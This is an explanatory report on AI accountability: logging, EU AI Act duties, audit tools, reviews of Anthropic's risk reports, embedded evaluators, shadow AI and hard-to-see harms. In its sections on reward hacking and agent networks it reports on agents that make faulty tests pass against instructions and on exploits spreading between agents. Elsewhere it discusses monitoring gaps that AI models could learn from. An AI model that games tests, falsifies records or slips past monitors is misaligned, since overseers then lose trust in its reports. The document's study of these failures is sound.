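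Nobody can investigate the deleted complaint either. Redaction, which removes sensitive details before storage, can also destroy evidence. If a customer's attachment contained a hidden instruction to approve the refund, and the shop's software removed the attachment's text, the log would no longer show why the agent paid. Redaction software can miss personal details too, so a program that removes names and addresses may leave in "I bought these for my chemotherapy sessions".

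The shop could keep amounts, delegation identifiers and policy versions for years but delete customers' messages after a few months unless there is a dispute. Staff who investigate refunds could open the messages when necessary, with a log of who read them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

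| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, under a written plan |

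Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. Article 21 lets authorities request access to the logs a provider controls.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and access to education, but not customer refunds. If the shop also used the agent to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the rules could apply.

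The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Monitoring under Article 72 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it has little practical effect before those dates.

Article 12 states what the records must be useful for, such as identifying risks and supporting monitoring after sale, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record. It also doesn't require hash chains. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that went out as a draft in 2025, is meant to provide more detail. Under Article 40, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

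The Act doesn't require a record of who authorised an agent's action. The closest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record who verified a match, but not who gave the system authority to act. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show which manager had authorised a payment.

### Tools for auditors

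Logs are useful for accountability only if someone outside the team that runs the system can examine them. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's action afterwards. If an agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer can use the GDPR to request their own data, but only an auditor with wider access could compare their case with others.

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and sorted audit tools into seven stages. Earlier versions of the study covered 390 tools, and the latest covers 435. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. Only 45 of the 390 tools were for discovering harms, a stage that includes incident databases and hotlines.

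So an auditor could easily find software to test the refund agent's accuracy, but might have to build a way for customers to report wrongful refusals. Many of the practitioners had built their own tools or adapted existing ones. They also had trouble getting high-quality, uncompromised data, a problem that better evaluation software wouldn't solve.

The count is a rough guide to what is available now. The team gathered the 390 tools in 2022 and 2023, before most current tools for AI agents existed, and found mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

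Internal auditors usually get better access and more cooperation than outsiders, but their work can give false assurance, which critics call "audit washing". Several AI developers have recently tried to combine internal and external auditing by giving outside evaluators internal access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. But it found that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR based its conclusion partly on other evidence, including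 its own tests of the model. Someone who read only that the two organisations agreed would have overestimated the quality of Anthropic's evidence.

Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

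They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made the company's monitoring look weaker than it did in the public version. Readers of the public report could therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every statement in the report was true.

Anthropic withheld descriptions of weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a future model could learn from them which behaviour its monitors tend to miss. The post also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which the company hadn't noticed at the time.

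Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they reviewed the company's account of its monitoring rather than the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

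According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently could not see it.

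By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. The difference may be partly due to the subject, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. It may also result from deeper access, which lets evaluators see more material that the developer won't allow them to publish.

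### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside the company developing the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise earlier or depend on the company's procedures. For example, outsiders can't tell from the model alone whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

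Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace and can require certain redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

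A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
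|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
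| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose | Whether findings depend on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

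METR also has an agreement with OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine its largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including the monitoring records, and look for failures that the company's monitors missed. This is a more direct check than the October review at Anthropic, because METR can compare the monitors' findings with what the models did. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

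OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

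These limits matter because staff can tell an assessor about events that never reached a log. An employee might know, for instance, that a monitor was switched off for a week but be reluctant to say so with the company involved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

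Both programmes are voluntary, and most of the work at OpenAI has only just begun. OpenAI's terms set out what assessors may see, but there is little evidence yet of how the company will use its rights to refuse access or request redactions.

### Why developers redact

Developers give two main reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It said its redactions from METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's agreement with Transluce similarly covers intellectual property and other non-public information.

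Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't check whether a particular redaction protects a secret or hides an embarrassing failure. Apollo's terms address this by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessor can judge whether OpenAI follows that rule, but the public has to rely on the assessor.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. If the evidence stayed private, a developer could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on the company Hugging Face,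 accepts that full openness isn't possible. Even the report on that investigation, which she considers fairly transparent, left out the team's prompts and code.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is outside the company's management, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. Transluce could publish a hash of the full report combined with a random number, which would stop people from using the hash to test guesses about the report's contents. A regulator or court that later obtained the report and the number could check that nobody had changed the report since the hash was published.

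## Which uses and harms appear in no record?

An assessor with full access to a shop's logs would not see that an employee had copied a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone. The logs would also omit any use of copies of models that other people run, and harm that customers suffer months later. Even when the logs are complete, an assessor can miss unwanted behavior that spreads from one agent to another.

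### Personal accounts and built-in AI features

Employers rarely log this kind of use, so the best evidence comes from asking workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) did this in the United States, and *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024. In the German survey, 64% used AI at work, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced the main tool they used. The other users weren't necessarily breaking a rule, since employers may tolerate tools they didn't introduce, but their employers are unlikely to have records of what they did with those tools.

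Employers therefore tend to underestimate AI use. Germany's employment research institute, IAB (2026), calls its survey of firms a lower bound because staff can use AI without the firm's knowledge. It also cites a figure of 31% for employees' use in 2025, less than half the share Arntz and colleagues found a year earlier. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since Arntz and colleagues counted any AI-based tool, including software that analyses images or produces diagnoses.

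The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that 39.2% of employed US adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. It is harder to find out how much of this use employers have approved. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, 39% of workers had used AI at work in the past year, 37% said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. These shares add up to 87%, so the groups may not overlap, and the figures don't prove that anyone used AI without approval.

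Surveys that ask employees about breaking AI rules find that it is common. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, done with the consultancy KPMG, covers 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports that 47% of employees who used generative AI platforms did so through personal accounts. That figure was measured from traffic data held by Netskope, a security software vendor whose customers may not be typical.

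Some employers are aware of the problem but can't measure it. In *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 8% of companies said private AI tools were widespread among their staff and 17% knew of isolated cases. Another 17% assumed staff used such tools but weren't sure.

Providing an approved tool may not solve this. Rao and colleagues note that staff who have one may still use a personal account for certain questions. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) adds that AI features inside ordinary workplace software reduce what an organisation can audit. If the shop's email program has a built-in assistant, an employee could use it to draft a refusal that never passes through the support agent, its validator or its filter.

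### Agents outside the inventory

An employee could also write a small agent and run it on a work laptop. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why the usual records would miss it. The network log shows an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery network that also carries unrelated websites, but not which program opened it. A list of installed software leaves out a script of a few dozen lines, because it runs without being installed.

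Behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify an AI agent either. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary developer tools. Canale and Soulis tested detection methods on "behavioural twins", programs that behave like an agent but talk to a non-AI service. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also tries to identify the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 artificial agents in most runs. They ran these tests on a single workstation, so the results are weak evidence of detection rates in a real company.

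When an agent ran intermittently, the detector found it in only about one scan in three. It scans once an hour, so if the scans were independent, it would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent within eight hours. It would probably miss an agent that ran once for two minutes. The detector also never reads content, so the shop would learn that an unapproved agent existed, but not which complaints it had handled.

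### Copies of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives no requests to monitor, and a local copy may produce no outside traffic. A participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another said people could fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations weren't monitoring for this.

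Rao and colleagues also point out that a developer needs staff and money indefinitely to review how others use its model, and that this use may not pass through any central organisation. If a fraud ring used its own copy of the model to write a thousand complaints about faulty headphones, the shop would have the complaints but no record of their origin. The model's developer couldn't notice the pattern either, because it would have no requests to group the way Anthropic does with Clio.

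### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents get passing scores by exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. This problem, called reward hacking, can arise even when every agent is logged. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, but that total counts some agents once per round. Counting each agent in the two largest multi-round experiments only once gives about 12,400.

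Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared file with their teammates' earlier code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

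| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. So blocking a bad action may be only a partial solution if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

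Agents may copy the cheat because they take the "accepted" label as permission, and also because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The label matters, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when the file marked it as accepted. In one experiment, just telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat.

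Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison isn't randomised, since the agents' own choices helped determine who had a cheating neighbour. The experiments with planted files are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

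### Why a monitor can miss the spread

A monitor that scores each agent separately could catch every one of these cheats and still report them as unrelated faults. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text might not connect them. The cheats are connected by what each agent had read beforehand. A default trace may show that an agent opened a file, but it omits the contents, and traces often don't continue from one agent to the next. Testing one agent at a time before release would also miss the connection, finding the 7% but not the 94%.

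Suppose several of the shop's agents share notes on past refunds. One agent approves a late refund by entering a false delivery date, the payment goes through, and the note records a success. Other agents read the note and do the same. Each refund is below 500 euros and has a valid delegation. To detect the spread, the shop would have to record which notes each agent read, then compare refunds by agents that had read the note with refunds by agents that hadn't. Showing such notes to a random half of the agents would make the comparison more reliable.

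It is unclear how far Vaid's results apply to refunds. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside these experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have learned exploits from one another through a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced them less than it appears.

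The technology site tbreak reported another case, in which an exploit spread among research agents through a shared library and helped them clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, such as by auditing the fake proofs or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop it. Their complaints would have been useful evidence for an overseer, but a monitor that scored only the submitted answers would not have recorded them.

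### Small refusals that fall on one group

Other harms are hard to see because each instance is small. Rao and colleagues cite the question of how an incident report can capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses 2% of justified refunds to customers writing in their first language and 6% to those writing in a second language. Suppose also that the first group reports 10% of these mistakes and the second group reports 2%.

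| Customers | Justified requests | Wrongly refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 9,000 | 180 | 18 |
| Second language | 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 240 | 19 |

The overall error rate is 2.4%, which might not worry anyone. The reports would be misleading because 18 of the 19 come from the group the agent treats better.

Checking a random sample might not help much. Among 200 justified requests, about 20 would come from second-language customers, with a 29% chance that none of those 20 had been wrongly refused. If the shop instead checked 500 requests from each group, it would expect about 10 mistakes in one and 30 in the other, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. But it would first have to know which customers belonged to which group. Rao and colleagues list this as a gap, since organisations want to understand who uses a system without collecting identifying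 information.

Some harm also takes time to appear. A customer refused in November might fall behind on a bill in January and go to a consumer organisation in June, when the shop may have already deleted the trace. Rao and colleagues note that tracking delayed effects may require extra logging and longer observation.

### Incident databases, user reports and field studies

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many organisations, so they can show that a failure at one company has already happened at another. Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria, and experts don't agree on what an "AI incident" is. Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures.

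As a result, the databases depend heavily on the press, as a participant in NIST's workshops complained. Journalists are likely to cover an agent that deletes a company's database, as happened at PocketOS. They are much less likely to cover 60 customers who each lost 20 euros, and those customers may not know about one another. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI systems are causing more harm, or that newspapers have become more interested in AI. No one can calculate a failure rate from the count alone, because the databases don't record how often the systems worked properly.

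User reports can include harm that is too small for the news, but only if people notice it and complain. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if doing so is too much work or they don't know they can. Workshop participants added that most people ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who answer may mainly be the unhappy ones. The shop could reduce this bias by contacting a random sample of refused customers instead of waiting for complaints.

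In a simple field study, researchers choose whom to observe and follow what happens in ordinary use. The study can include people who would never complain and compare them with similar people whom the system treated differently. But it covers only organisations that agree to take part, which may be the more careful ones. It can also be slow. One workshop participant said that months could pass before an organisation approved a study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. By then, the organisation might have replaced its model.

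### Connecting use with outcomes

Some research connects AI use with its results, but mostly for workers rather than for the people whom AI systems affect. Arntz and colleagues linked their survey to German administrative records. Workers whose employer had introduced their main AI tool used AI more often, received more training, and reported larger productivity gains and more supervision by AI than workers who had found a tool themselves. But the productivity gains are the workers' own estimates, and employers that introduce AI tools may differ from others in ways that also affect productivity. The study records how often people used AI, but not what they asked it or whether a customer was harmed.

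The shop could link refund decisions to later events more directly by keeping each decision's identifier and matching it with events such as a disputed card payment, a second complaint or a ruling by a consumer body. If decisions from one version of the agent led to twice as many disputes as those from the previous version, the shop would have good reason to investigate, provided the cases were otherwise similar. Customers who gave up after the first refusal would appear in none of these records.
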